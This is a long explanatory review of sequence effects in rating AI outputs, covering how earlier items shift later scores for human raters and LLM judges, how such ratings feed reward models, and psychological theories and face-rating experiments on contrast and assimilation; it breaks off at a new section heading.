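# Contrast effects in rating AI outputs: how items seen earlier shift the score of the next

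## What a contrast effect is and how AI outputs are rated

People who rate AI outputs usually rate many in a row, and the score they give one output can depend on what they saw just before it. Suppose a rater scores chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and one answer explains how to repot an orchid. It is correct but a little wordy, and it leaves out when to water the plant afterwards. If the rater has just read an excellent answer, the omission stands out and they give a 4. If they have just read an answer that recommends ordinary garden soil, which would probably kill the orchid, the same text looks competent and they give a 6.

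That is a contrast effect, in which the score moves away from the earlier items, so an item looks worse after a good one and better after a poor one. The score can also move towards the earlier items, which is called assimilation. For example, a rater who has just given a 7 may stay close to that number and give the orchid answer a 6. Both are sequence effects, a term that covers any influence of earlier items, or of their scores, on the current item's score. The distinction between items and scores matters because a rater can react against the last answer while staying near the last number, and the two influences then partly cancel.

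Raters occasionally notice the effect in themselves. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, scoring texts for subjectivity, tended to give a text a lower score after several highly subjective ones in a row than they would have given it after more objective ones. This is one person's impression, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it comes from ordinary labelling work and the direction is clearly contrast. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which may explain part of their disagreement.

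The simplest measure is the autocorrelation, the correlation between each score in a sequence and the score just before it. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, follows the common convention of counting a positive correlation as assimilation and a negative one as contrast. This convention can mislead, because things other than the previous item can make neighbouring scores alike.

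### Effects that look similar

A serial-position effect is the influence of an item's place in the order (first, middle, last), regardless of its neighbours' quality. Contest juries, for example, often favour whoever performs late. Any steady rise or fall over a session also makes neighbouring scores similar, which looks like assimilation in an autocorrelation. In the diving data, Kramer found that scores across whole events correlated positively with those for the preceding dive, by as much as 0.29. But scores also fell as the competition went on, largely because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds, so high scores clustered early and low scores clustered late. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the scores showed contrast instead of assimilation.

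Experimenters guard against this by counterbalancing, which means arranging the orders so that each item appears equally often in each position, or equally often after each other item. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a test for order effects. People rate the same items twice, some in the same order and some in a new order. If order matters, the two rounds of ratings should differ more when the order has changed. The test does not show which way the scores moved, and it would also pick up serial-position effects.

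Raters also differ in how strict they are, and one rater's strictness can drift over days or weeks. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied human reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw scores stopped rising, which hid an improvement that Zhang and Esposito estimated at 0.53 standard deviations after adjusting for the reviewers.

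Drift within a single person can be just as hard to see. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. A contrast effect would depend on the quality of the items immediately before, but this annotator's threshold seems to have moved between sittings. Random ordering helps because the shift then affects all groups of items alike, so comparisons between groups suffer less than absolute rates do. Organisers can also put an anchor item, whose quality is known, in every batch to hold the rater's scale steady. If the anchor's score changes, the scale has probably moved.

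The last effect that resembles a contrast effect occurs mostly in LLM judges, which are large language models that score or compare outputs. Many of them favour whichever answer is in a particular slot of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed four judges pairs of news summaries in both orders and forced them to choose. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge picked the same slot both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% to 53% of pairs. The favoured slot was usually the one next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. The strength of the preference varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a negligible slot preference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.11 on its scale) and a strong preference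 for the second slot for Claude-Haiku-4.5 (−2.35).

A contrast effect requires an item's score to change when the quality of its neighbour changes. Slot preference is different because the judge sees the same two texts in either order, so the quality of each text's neighbour stays constant.

A single dataset can contain all of these influences. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) therefore presents a statistical model with separate terms for a rater's severity, dependence on the subject rated immediately before, and gradual change over the sequence in how sharply the rater tells good from bad.

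### How people and models rate outputs today

Whether a sequence effect can arise depends on which items the rater sees together and which in succession. From here on, "batch" means a set of items that one rater gets in one session or one model gets in one prompt.

In pointwise rating the rater scores one output at a time on a scale. Machine translation offers a well-documented current example. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, present a rating platform that the organisers of a large annual translation contest used in 2026. Its raters can score a translation from 0 to 100, or mark the errors in it first and then give the score. The order of the items depends on how the organisers hand them out:

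- They can fix in advance which items each rater sees.
- They can let all raters draw at random from one common pool. This balances the load only on average, and a pessimistic rater may happen to see one system more often than the others.
- They can let the software send more items from the systems that are currently winning. This saves money, but it presumably also means that a rater who joins late works through a stronger run of outputs than one who joined early.

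Zouhar and Kocmi point out that order affects what annotators do. Their platform can also show several translations of the same source side by side, each with its own score, a format that falls between rating and comparing.

In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs together and chooses the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common way to collect human preferences for training. Raters usually also indicate how much better the chosen output is, such as "slightly better" or "much better". In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each of 40,476 pairs on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team then averaged the three judgements that agreed best.

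In a pairwise design, order includes both the left or right position of each item within a pair and the sequence of pairs over a session. Wang and colleagues tested for a left-right bias and found a mean preference of −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so people as a group favoured neither side. This doesn't show whether a lopsided pair changes how people judge the next one. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling influences preferences as one of the field's open questions. The work is repetitive, since under a typical contract, a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks.

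People's choices vary even when the items stay the same. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. To show that a neighbouring item changed a judgement, researchers have to find more change than this noise would produce, which takes a fair amount of data.

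Some teams ask for a ranking of several answers to one prompt. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had people rank between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The answers appear in some order on the screen or in the prompt, and each is judged alongside better or worse ones. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), LLM judges produced 15,000 rankings of five answers each. An answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the list, whereas it would be 20% at every position if order had no effect. The spread is small, but the researchers still randomised the order for every call. Randomising removes a systematic advantage for one position, though any single answer may still have appeared near others that made it look worse.

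The fourth arrangement exists only because of language models. To save money, practitioners put many unrelated items into one prompt and ask an LLM judge for a verdict on each. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines batches of 25 and cites an earlier study of text annotation in the social sciences, in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But batching no longer guarantees that the verdicts are independent. When the model generates its verdict on the twelfth item in a batch of 25, its input contains the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts it has already produced.

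Human graders marked one student's answer to a science question correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also graded it correct when the answer stood alone in the prompt. In two random batches the model graded the same answer only partly correct, and in another it graded it correct, each time with high confidence. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict within a batch. Xie and Alanwar count such cases with a flip rate, the share of items whose pass/fail decision changes when only the surrounding items or their order change. The flip rate covers every kind of dependence on context, including contrast, assimilation and position effects, so a high rate alone does not show that a model marks items down after good ones.

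### From judgements to a reward model

Ratings and comparisons are often used only to report which system is better. They are also used as training data, usually for a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is and is then used to train another model.

Lambert describes the standard procedure. Developers collect prompts and sample two or more answers to each one, preferably from the model they are training or a close relative of it. Raters compare the answers, and for each pair the developers record which one was chosen and which was rejected. They usually discard the strength of the preference. They then build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, the reward, and training the whole model until chosen answers tend to get higher rewards than rejected ones. Finally, the model being trained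 writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two quality scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

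If rA = 2 and rB = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when the difference is 2. It depends only on the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73.

Training uses the formula in reverse. The developers know the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. In the example, a rater who chooses A adds 0.31 to this loss and a rater who chooses B adds 1.31, so the surprising choice has a larger effect on the scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted difference is about 1. Anything that influences the raters, including the order of items, can therefore affect the rewards.

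A reward model can score responses one at a time even if people judged its training data in pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, calls one of its reward models "pointwise" because it scores each response separately. The developers use those scores to guide reinforcement learning, but they trained the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

Pointwise human ratings can also be turned into preference pairs. One simple method takes the highest-rated answer to a prompt as the chosen one and pairs it with a randomly selected lower-rated answer. Contrast effects can then change which answer is chosen. Suppose the rater gave a rival to the orchid answer a 5 elsewhere in the session, without comparing the two directly. The orchid answer would be rejected if it followed an excellent answer and got a 4, but chosen if it followed a poor one and got a 6.

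### Direction and size

Anyone who relies on such scores needs to know how far and in which direction earlier items shift them, and when the shift matters for ranking systems or for training. A shift of a fifth of a point might average out over a thousand ratings in random order but still decide whether an item near the pass mark passes.

The evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. Gymnastics judges at the 2004 Olympics showed assimilation, according to research that Kramer reviews, but a study of the 2009 world championships in the same sport found no effect of the previous performance. The divers Kramer studied did better after a poor dive, which is a contrast effect. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites the "Idol" television contests, where singers tended to get worse evaluations after a weak contestant, which is assimilation. *Sequential effects in preference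 decision* calls the earlier results contradictory and adds an experiment that found assimilation.

Studies may conflict partly because not all of them can separate the influence of the previous item from that of the previous rating. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, estimated the two separately by having 25 people rate faces for attractiveness. The same people showed both effects at once, as their ratings moved away from the attractiveness of the previous face (a standardised coefficient of −0.11) and towards the rating they had just given (+0.21). A study that only correlates successive scores would measure the two effects combined, and could report assimilation in data that also contain contrast.

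## Theories of why an earlier item moves a later score

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms by which an earlier item could shift a later score, many of them first worked out for simple judgements such as how loud a tone is. A mechanism that pushes scores in only one direction cannot produce both of the shifts that Huang and colleagues found in face ratings. A theory is useful to someone collecting ratings only if it predicts the direction of the shift before the data come in, and if some possible result would count against it.

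### Judging against an average

According to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which dates from the 1940s, people judge an item against a weighted average of all the relevant things they have encountered, including items they have just seen and earlier ones they remember. Helson called this average the adaptation level. An item at that level seems average, and people judge other items by how far above or below it they fall.

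Suppose a rater sees five chatbot answers with qualities of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 out of 10. The mean is 4.4, so the answer of quality 6 is 1.6 points above it and looks good. In a batch of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the mean is 7.6, and the same answer is 1.6 points below it. The theory therefore predicts contrast, because every good answer raises the average and makes the next answer look worse. Scores that moved towards the quality of earlier items would be evidence against the theory.

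Earlier experience also enters the average. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, describe a study in which people of different ages said when an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten put the middle at 36, students at 41 and people in their seventies at 49. An experienced rater likewise starts a session with many past answers in mind, so one excellent answer should move their average less than a newcomer's. The theory doesn't fix the weights in advance, so it predicts the direction of the shift but not its size.

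It also implies that only the average of the earlier items matters. Two batches with the same mean should shift an item's score equally, even if the item ranks near the top of one and in the middle of the other.

### Range and rank

Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory (1965) denies this. It represents the context as a whole distribution, and the judgement J of an item is a compromise between two quantities:

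J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's place in the range, which is its distance from the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its rank, counted from the bottom and rescaled so that the worst item gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weight w sets how much the range counts. Birnbaum and Rouvere attach w to the rank instead, but they report that it is typically about 0.5, and at 0.5 both versions give the same result.

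With w = 0.5, the answer of quality 6 fares as follows:

- In the batch 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, R = (6 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.8. The answer is fourth from the bottom of five, so F = (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and J = 0.775.
- In the batch 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, R = (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.2. The answer is second from the bottom, so F = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, and J = 0.225.

On a scale from 1 to 7, these values correspond to scores of about 5.7 and 2.4, which is again a contrast effect. A better item in the batch lowers the answer's relative rank, and it also lowers R if it extends the top of the range.

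The theory implies that average judgements can mislead anyone who compares batches. The average J is 0.49 in the first batch and 0.51 in the second, although the answers in the second are more than three points better on average. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci shows that the mean judgement generally depends on how skewed the batch is. A batch would get a high average if most of its answers were good and a few were dreadful, and a low average if most were poor and a few were brilliant.

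Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the two theories with salaries. They asked people to imagine finding a list of what 22 colleagues earned for the same job, and to rate how happy they would be with each salary from 1 to 7. Two versions of the list both ran from $40,000 to $52,000, but the salaries clustered differently. In the first, $46,000 was ninth from the bottom and the mean was about $45,700. In the second, it was fourteenth and the mean was about $46,400. If people judged against the mean, $46,000 should have looked slightly worse in the second list. If they used range and rank, it should have looked better, because its position in the range (R) was 0.5 in both lists while its relative rank (F) rose from 0.38 to 0.62. People rated it significantly higher in the second list. The two rating curves also crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000, which range–frequency theory predicts and comparison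 with a single average can't explain.

Rank alone could also explain the crossings. According to decision by sampling, a rival account, people only count how many remembered items are better or worse, which amounts to setting w to 0. But when Birnbaum and Rouvere changed the lowest and highest salaries in further experiments, the height and slope of the curves changed in ways this account does not explain.

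The salary evidence has some weaknesses. The main comparison leaves out 104 of the 325 participants, 64 from one version and 40 from the other. Most of those left out gave every salary the same rating. The participants also read the whole list before they rated anything. A person who scores chatbot answers one by one learns the distribution along the way, so the theory needs a further assumption about which earlier items count and for how long.

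In this theory too, experience from outside the batch weakens the effect. When Birnbaum and Rouvere fitted the theory to groups with different incomes, it implied a range of about $27,000 to $58,000 for the lowest earners and $39,000 to $69,000 for the highest, though all had seen the same span of salaries. If a rater already knows that chatbot answers run from 1 to 10, R for the answer of quality 6 is 5/9 in both batches, and only F changes. J becomes 0.65 and 0.40, so the gap between the batches shrinks from 0.55 to 0.25.

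Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to judgements of hypothetical students based on their exam scores, a task closer to rating answers. The theory would again be weakened if scores moved towards the quality of neighbouring items.

### Starting from the last score

The simplest source of assimilation is the rater's own previous response. The psychologist Wendell Garner suggested in 1953 that people who are unsure tend to repeat their last response. DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, turn this idea into a formula in which each response is a weighted mean of the current impression and the last response. They also describe a second possibility, that people judge the new item relative to the last item and its score together.

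The two versions predict that different errors will occur. A rater who stays close to the last number pulls every new score towards it, whereas a rater who uses the last answer as a reference point carries over only mistakes in its score. Suppose the last answer deserved and got a 5, the new one deserves a 4, and the last trial has a weight of one half. The first rater gives (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. The second sees that the new answer is one point worse and correctly gives a 4. If the last answer had wrongly received a 6, the first rater would give a 5, and the second would give a 4.5 because half of the one-point error carries over.

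If uncertainty makes people repeat themselves, their last response should influence the next one more when the items are harder to judge. DeCarlo and Cross review two experiments in which people judged the distance between two dots, and the experimenter made the dots dimmer and showed them more briefly. The weight on the last response rose from 0.14 to 0.42 when people answered with numbers, as expected, but fell from 0.27 to 0.18 when they expressed the distance as a duration.

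Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, used feedback to test whether people repeat earlier numbers out of habit or use them as a reference point. They asked 28 people to guess the prices of a series of women's shoes from photographs. Each guess moved towards the previous guess (a standardised coefficient of +0.16) and away from the previous shoe's true price (−0.06). Another 28 people did the same task but saw the true price after each guess. This feedback should not remove a habit of repeating numbers, but it should change the reference point, because people can now use the true price instead of their own guess. The pull of the previous guess nearly disappeared (+0.05, not statistically significant), and guesses now moved towards the previous true price (+0.07), which favours the reference-point explanation. Raters of AI outputs often have no true score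 to see, so their own last score remains the obvious comparison.

In other models, the reference point can come from further back. In Petrov and Anderson's ANCHOR model, people compare each item with one of several remembered anchors, and are more likely to pick an anchor that is recent or similar to the current item. This suggests the pull should be strongest between similar neighbours. Matthews and Stewart found that pattern among people who got no feedback on the shoes, but it was not statistically reliable in their other two experiments.

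The direction of the effect may depend on how far back the earlier item was. Lockhead and King (1983), in *A Memory Model of Sequential Effects in Scaling Tasks*, report that people judge a tone as too similar to the one just before it and too different from tones further back. They explain both effects with a two-stage model of memory. Matthews and Stewart found no consistent influence from two items back in any of their experiments, so this pattern may not extend from tones to more complex objects.

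### Looking for similarities or differences

Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model (2003) uses one process to explain why a judgement moves towards a comparison item or away from it. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023), a review that Mussweiler co-wrote, describes the steps. A person first forms a quick overall impression of whether the new item resembles the comparison item, based on salient features such as category or extremity. If the two seem alike, the person looks for further similarities, which then come to mind more easily and pull the judgement towards the comparison item. If they seem different, the person looks for differences, and the judgement moves away.

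A rater who has just read an excellent answer about repotting an orchid might see another gardening answer as similar and look for its strengths. If the second answer were about tax law, or plainly much worse, the rater might notice mainly what it lacks. This explanation can fit either assimilation or contrast, because one can decide after seeing the scores whether the answers must have seemed similar or different.

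The model predicts assimilation to moderate comparison items and contrast with extreme ones, but Unkelbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined where moderate ends. A meta-analysis they cite found mostly contrast and little assimilation, which looks like evidence against the model. The model's defenders can answer that the meta-analysis did not account for how extreme the comparison items were, and that researchers tend to choose starkly different ones.

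Barker and Imhoff tried to make the model testable by predicting the shape of a curve instead of a single direction. As Unkelbach and colleagues recount, participants judged a neutral computer-generated face that appeared beside another face. The second face varied in 81 small steps from four standard deviations below neutral to four above. The judgement should at first move towards the second face as that face becomes more extreme, then turn back, and eventually end up on the opposite side. The results were mixed:

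- For extraversion the curve had the predicted shape, with assimilation up to about one standard deviation on either side.
- For trustworthiness the curve bent as predicted, but even the most extreme faces did not produce actual contrast.
- For dominance there was no reliable assimilation near the middle, only a growing tendency towards contrast at the extremes.

When the researchers drew the question wordings at random from a longer list, the predicted curve also appeared for trustworthiness and dominance, so the exceptions probably came from particular questions. In another experiment, telling people to focus on similarities made their judgements more assimilative, which was the direction predicted in advance.

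But the turning point moved with the wording of the question, and the model doesn't predict where it will lie for a new kind of item. For two consecutive chatbot answers of different quality, the model mostly explains the direction of the shift after the fact. It would predict the direction if someone first measured how similar raters find the answers, or told raters what to look for. The experiments also showed the faces side by side, so they provide little evidence about the effect of an item that the rater has already scored and can no longer see.

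### Expecting alternation and holding back extreme scores

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance events even out in the short run, so that tails is "due" after several heads. A rater who has passed three answers in a row may feel that a failure is due and lean towards failing the fourth. The lower score looks like a contrast effect, but it comes from the rater's expectation about the sequence, and the fourth answer need not seem any worse than it would alone.

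The gambler's fallacy differs from ordinary contrast in that it depends on earlier verdicts, so an answer that barely passed should affect the next decision as much as one that passed brilliantly. If the brilliant answer lowered the next score more, as ordinary contrast predicts, that would count against the fallacy as the explanation. The fallacy's effect should also grow with the length of a streak. It should be weakest when raters know that the order is random and that no fixed share has to fail, though this knowledge may not eliminate it, since gamblers also know that coins are random.

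On scales with many values, the evidence so far suggests that the gambler's fallacy is not the main influence. The fallacy predicts that a response will move away from the previous one, but the weight on the previous response is positive in all twelve sets of results that DeCarlo and Cross list, which means responses moved toward it. However, the participants were judging loudness and distance, and had less reason to expect alternation than someone deciding between pass and fail.

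Calibration concerns the start of a session, when range–frequency theory has difficulty because the rater has seen too few items to determine R and F reliably. If the rater used only the items seen so far, an answer of quality 6 would get the highest possible score after 2, 3 and 4, and the lowest possible after 8, 9 and 10. In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue that raters instead avoid extreme scores until they know the range. An examiner who gives the first student the top grade would have to give the same grade to a better student later.

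The account predicts that good items score lower at the start than later, and that poor items score higher. To test this, Unkelbach and colleagues showed students and professors videos of oral exams in series of six, and compared the grades the same performances got when shown first and when shown fifth. Good performances received the top grade in 11.5% of cases when shown fifth and never when shown first. Poor ones failed in 30.6% of cases when shown fifth and 22.4% when shown first.

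Calibration is a serial-position effect, but it can be mistaken for contrast. Both predict that a good answer will score higher after four poor ones than when rated first. If the four earlier answers are also good, calibration still predicts a higher score than when rated first, while contrast predicts a lower one. Keeping the answer's position fixed and changing only its neighbours also distinguishes the two.

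Decision by sampling can also explain why raters avoid extreme scores early in a series, without assuming that they want to be consistent. At the start, raters can compare an item only with cases in long-term memory, which contains better and worse cases than the series is likely to include, so nothing looks extreme. In response, Unkelbach and Memmert point to a gymnastics study in which judges gave fewer extreme verdicts on a single performance when they expected to see more performances. Memory of earlier items cannot explain that difference, although they call the evidence only suggestive. If raters avoided extreme scores just as much when they expected a single item, the calibration account would be wrong.

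### Two forces in one equation

A simple equation allows contrast with the last item and assimilation to the last score at the same time:

r(t) = q(t) + a·r(t−1) − c·q(t−1)

Here r(t) is the score of the item in position t and q(t) is its quality, each measured from its average. The coefficient a is how strongly the score is pulled towards the last score, and c is how strongly it is pushed away from the last item's quality. Adaptation-level and range–frequency theory imply c > 0. A tendency to repeat the last score gives a > 0, and the gambler's fallacy gives a < 0. The reference-point version of response anchoring gives a = c, since only the last error, r(t−1) − q(t−1), carries over. Selective accessibility does not fit a constant c, because the direction of its effect changes with similarity, and calibration would need an extra term for position.

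Suppose the last score pulls the next one toward it with strength a = 0.3, and the last answer's quality pushes the next score away with strength c = 0.2. If the last answer was 2 points better than average and the rater scored it 2 points above average, the next score shifts by 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.2, which looks like assimilation. If the rater scored the same answer only 1 point above average, the next score shifts by 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1, which looks like contrast, even though a and c haven't changed.

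A study that records only the quality of the previous item cannot see this. On average, one extra point of quality in the last item also raises its score by one point, so the next score changes by a − c. With items in random order and no other source of error, the autocorrelation of the scores is

(a − c)(1 − ac)/(1 + c² − 2ac)

The autocorrelation has the same sign as a − c for moderate values of a and c. If a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, it is about +0.20, and if the values are swapped, it is about −0.19. If both are 0.3, it is zero, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the order had no influence. But random errors in the scores carry over with strength a, so they push the autocorrelation up even when a and c are equal.

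The problem appears in three of the loudness experiments that DeCarlo and Cross review. When the previous tone was the only earlier influence in the analysis, its coefficient was positive (0.055, 0.177 and 0.100). Adding the previous response to the analysis made the coefficients negative (−0.026, −0.111 and −0.104). The equation predicts this reversal whenever a is larger than c.

Adding both influences does not settle the matter, however. DeCarlo and Cross show that a negative coefficient can appear even if the previous item has no effect at all. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error, r(t) = q(t) + e(t), and the error fades slowly because the rater's mood or attention changes slowly. If a share p of the error survives to the next item, then e(t) is p·e(t−1) plus something new. The last error is just r(t−1) − q(t−1), so

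r(t) = q(t) + p·r(t−1) − p·q(t−1) + new error

This is the two-force equation with a = c = p. The apparent contrast comes entirely from a rater being a little generous for several items in a row. Evidence of real contrast therefore requires c to be larger than a. When scores rise by less than a point for each point of quality, c must exceed a multiplied by that slope. DeCarlo and Cross made this correction for the twelve sets of results and found that the previous item's influence was slightly assimilative in eleven of them.

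The same correction changes the interpretation of the price experiments. The unstandardised weights were 0.432 on the current shoe's price and 0.162 on the previous guess, so lingering errors alone would give the previous price a weight of about −0.07. Matthews and Stewart found −0.049. In a similar experiment with chairs, lingering errors would give −0.083, and the observed weight was −0.034. Neither experiment shows more contrast than lingering errors would produce, though a genuine push away from the previous item combined with a stronger pull toward it would fit the results equally well. Matthews and Stewart checked for a steady drift over the session, but that check would miss errors that wander up and down.

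Separating a from c also takes a lot of data, because the last score, r(t−1), differs from the last item's quality, q(t−1), only when that score was wrong. Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2023), in *The push–pull of serial dependence effects*, estimate from simulations that about 10,000 judgements are needed even under ideal conditions, and that 5,000 would reveal both forces only about three times in four. They studied judgements of tilted stripes, where the true angle is known. The quality of a chatbot answer has to be estimated first, for example from the scores of raters who saw it in other orders, and errors in that estimate make a and c even harder to separate.

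The two forces may not be constant either. Sulem (2025), in *Response Strategy Reverses Serial Dependence*, found that telling participants in face perception experiments to answer faster increased the push away from the previous face. *Post-perceptual decision determines the direction of serial dependence in visual perception* disputes that there are two separate forces. It proposes that perception starts with a strong push away from the last stimulus, that a single later correction reduces this push, and that the net direction depends on how clear the current stimulus is. In either case, values of a and c estimated from careful raters might not hold for hurried ones.

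## Laboratory experiments on faces, food and music

In a laboratory, researchers can shuffle the items separately for each participant, so that a good item is as likely to follow a poor one as another good one. If ratings still depend on the quality of the previous item, that item must have caused the difference. Researchers can seldom draw this conclusion from contest records, because strong competitors may appear close together for other reasons. But shuffling randomizes only the previous item, not the rating it received, and a rater's generous mood can raise both that rating and the next.

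### Separating the last face from the last rating

Huang and colleagues statistically separated the effect of the previous face from the effect of the previous rating. Their 25 participants, all women at a Chinese university, rated 80 photographs of men from 1 to 8, then rated them again in a new order. Another 26 people had already rated the photographs, and their average rating of each face served as its value. Participants rated a face 0.21 points higher for each point their previous rating was above average, and 0.23 points lower for each point the previous face's value was above average. All 25 participants showed the effect of the previous face, and 24 showed the effect of the previous rating.

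Rating errors that fade slowly could produce the same numbers. Ratings rose by 1.09 points for each point of a face's value, so such errors alone would give the previous face a weight of −1.09 × 0.213, or about −0.23. Huang and colleagues found −0.226, so the regression doesn't establish that the contrast is real.

Kramer and Jones (2020), in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*, doubted the contrast for a related reason. A face's value and the rating it receives are closely correlated (about 0.58 in their data), so their influences are hard to separate in a regression. They ran five experiments in which groups of 35 to 41 students rated 100 women's faces from 0 to 9. They then estimated the influence of the previous face with and without the previous rating in the model. The table gives the change in the next rating, in points, for a one-point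 difference in the previous rating or the previous face's value.

| What was on the screen | Previous rating | Previous face, alongside the rating | Previous face, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current face only | +0.23 | −0.14 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Current and previous faces | +0.24 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Previous, current and next faces | +0.16 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.11 |
| All 100 faces | +0.26 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
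| Current face only, circular rating scale | +0.26 | −0.17 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Whenever the previous face was analysed alone, the contrast disappeared or became assimilation. Kramer and Jones found the same when they reanalysed Huang and colleagues' 2018 data. They concluded that the two separate weights cannot be interpreted.

However, two real effects, a pull toward the previous rating and a push away from the previous face's value, would together produce the same table. In the first experiment, each extra point of value raised a face's own rating by 0.87 points. Each point of that rating would pull the next rating up by 0.23, for a total of 0.20. Subtracting the direct push of 0.14 leaves +0.06, close to the +0.03 that Kramer and Jones measured. Researchers have to change the task to find out whether the push is real.

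Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015) did this in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments* by having participants rate one face for attractiveness, the next for hair darkness, the next for attractiveness again, and so on. According to ScienceBlog's *Penn study sees changing faces of beauty*, the researchers chose hair darkness because a preliminary experiment had found it unrelated to attractiveness. A high darkness rating therefore doesn't indicate whether the face was attractive. Kramer and Jones report that the study had 30 participants and that 28 other people supplied the baseline ratings.

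Attractiveness ratings moved towards the hair-darkness rating the participant had just given and away from the attractiveness of the face they had just seen. Fading errors can't easily explain the contrast with the previous face, because the previous rating was of hair darkness and so contained no error in judging attractiveness. They could still explain the assimilation towards the previous rating, if people go through spells of using high numbers for everything.

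Kramer and Pustelnik (2021), in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, removed one influence at a time. In one task, 62 people looked at a face for three seconds without rating it, and then rated a second face. Each extra point of attractiveness in the first face lowered the rating of the second by 0.14 points. Because there was no earlier rating to confuse the analysis, this is the clearest evidence in this section that the previous item itself can cause contrast. The estimate matches the one from Kramer and Jones's first experiment.

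In the other task, the same people selected a number they were given, then rated a face. Each extra point in that number raised the rating by only 0.02 points, which was not quite statistically significant. This suggests that people don't simply repeat or stay near the last number. The assimilation in other experiments may require people to judge the previous item, either because they use that item and its score as a reference point or because errors in judgement carry over to the next rating.

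### Evidence from perception research

Vision researchers study a similar influence called serial dependence, in which people judge a stimulus as more like the previous one than it is. For example, after seeing stripes tilted left, someone may report that the next stripes tilt further left than they do. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* (2026) distinguishes this from perceptual adaptation, in which long exposure to one stimulus makes the next one look less like it.

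The main dispute is whether the attraction begins in perception or when people decide how to respond. Recent work mostly favours the decision stage. Shan, Hajonides and Myers (2025), in *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making*, describe a two-stage model in which adaptation first pushes perception away from the last stimulus, and the decision then pulls the response back towards it. *Exploring the role of serial dependence in visual time perception* (2025) reports a matching pattern, in which responses shifted towards the previous response and away from the previous stimulus.

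*Opposing serial effects of stimulus and choice in speech perception* (2024) found opposing influences in hearing too, and reviews other evidence for the decision account. The attraction grows when people must remember the stimulus for longer, and it can occur even when they only imagine the earlier stimulus. In some experiments it disappears when people make their choice about a different feature. That last finding does not fit easily with the pull from hair darkness to attractiveness, though people in the face experiments gave both judgements as numbers.

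But perception may still contribute to the pull towards the last response. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* (2024) reports that the previous response predicted the bias better than the previous stimulus did, but notes that a response may be a better record of what the person saw. Maldonado Moscoso, Burr and Cicchini (2023), in *Serial dependence improves performance and biases confidence-based decisions*, offer evidence for a perceptual origin. Participants chose which of two noisy striped patches to judge, one of which repeated an earlier tilt. The researchers found better performance, which they argue is evidence of an influence on perception because an influence on the decision alone would bias people's judgements without sharpening them.

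The perception research supports the idea that two opposing forces act on ratings more strongly than it supports any one explanation of them. Perception tasks also have correct answers, such as the true tilt, so researchers can measure people's errors, whereas they can only estimate errors in ratings of beauty.

### Sweetness, music and the rest of the series

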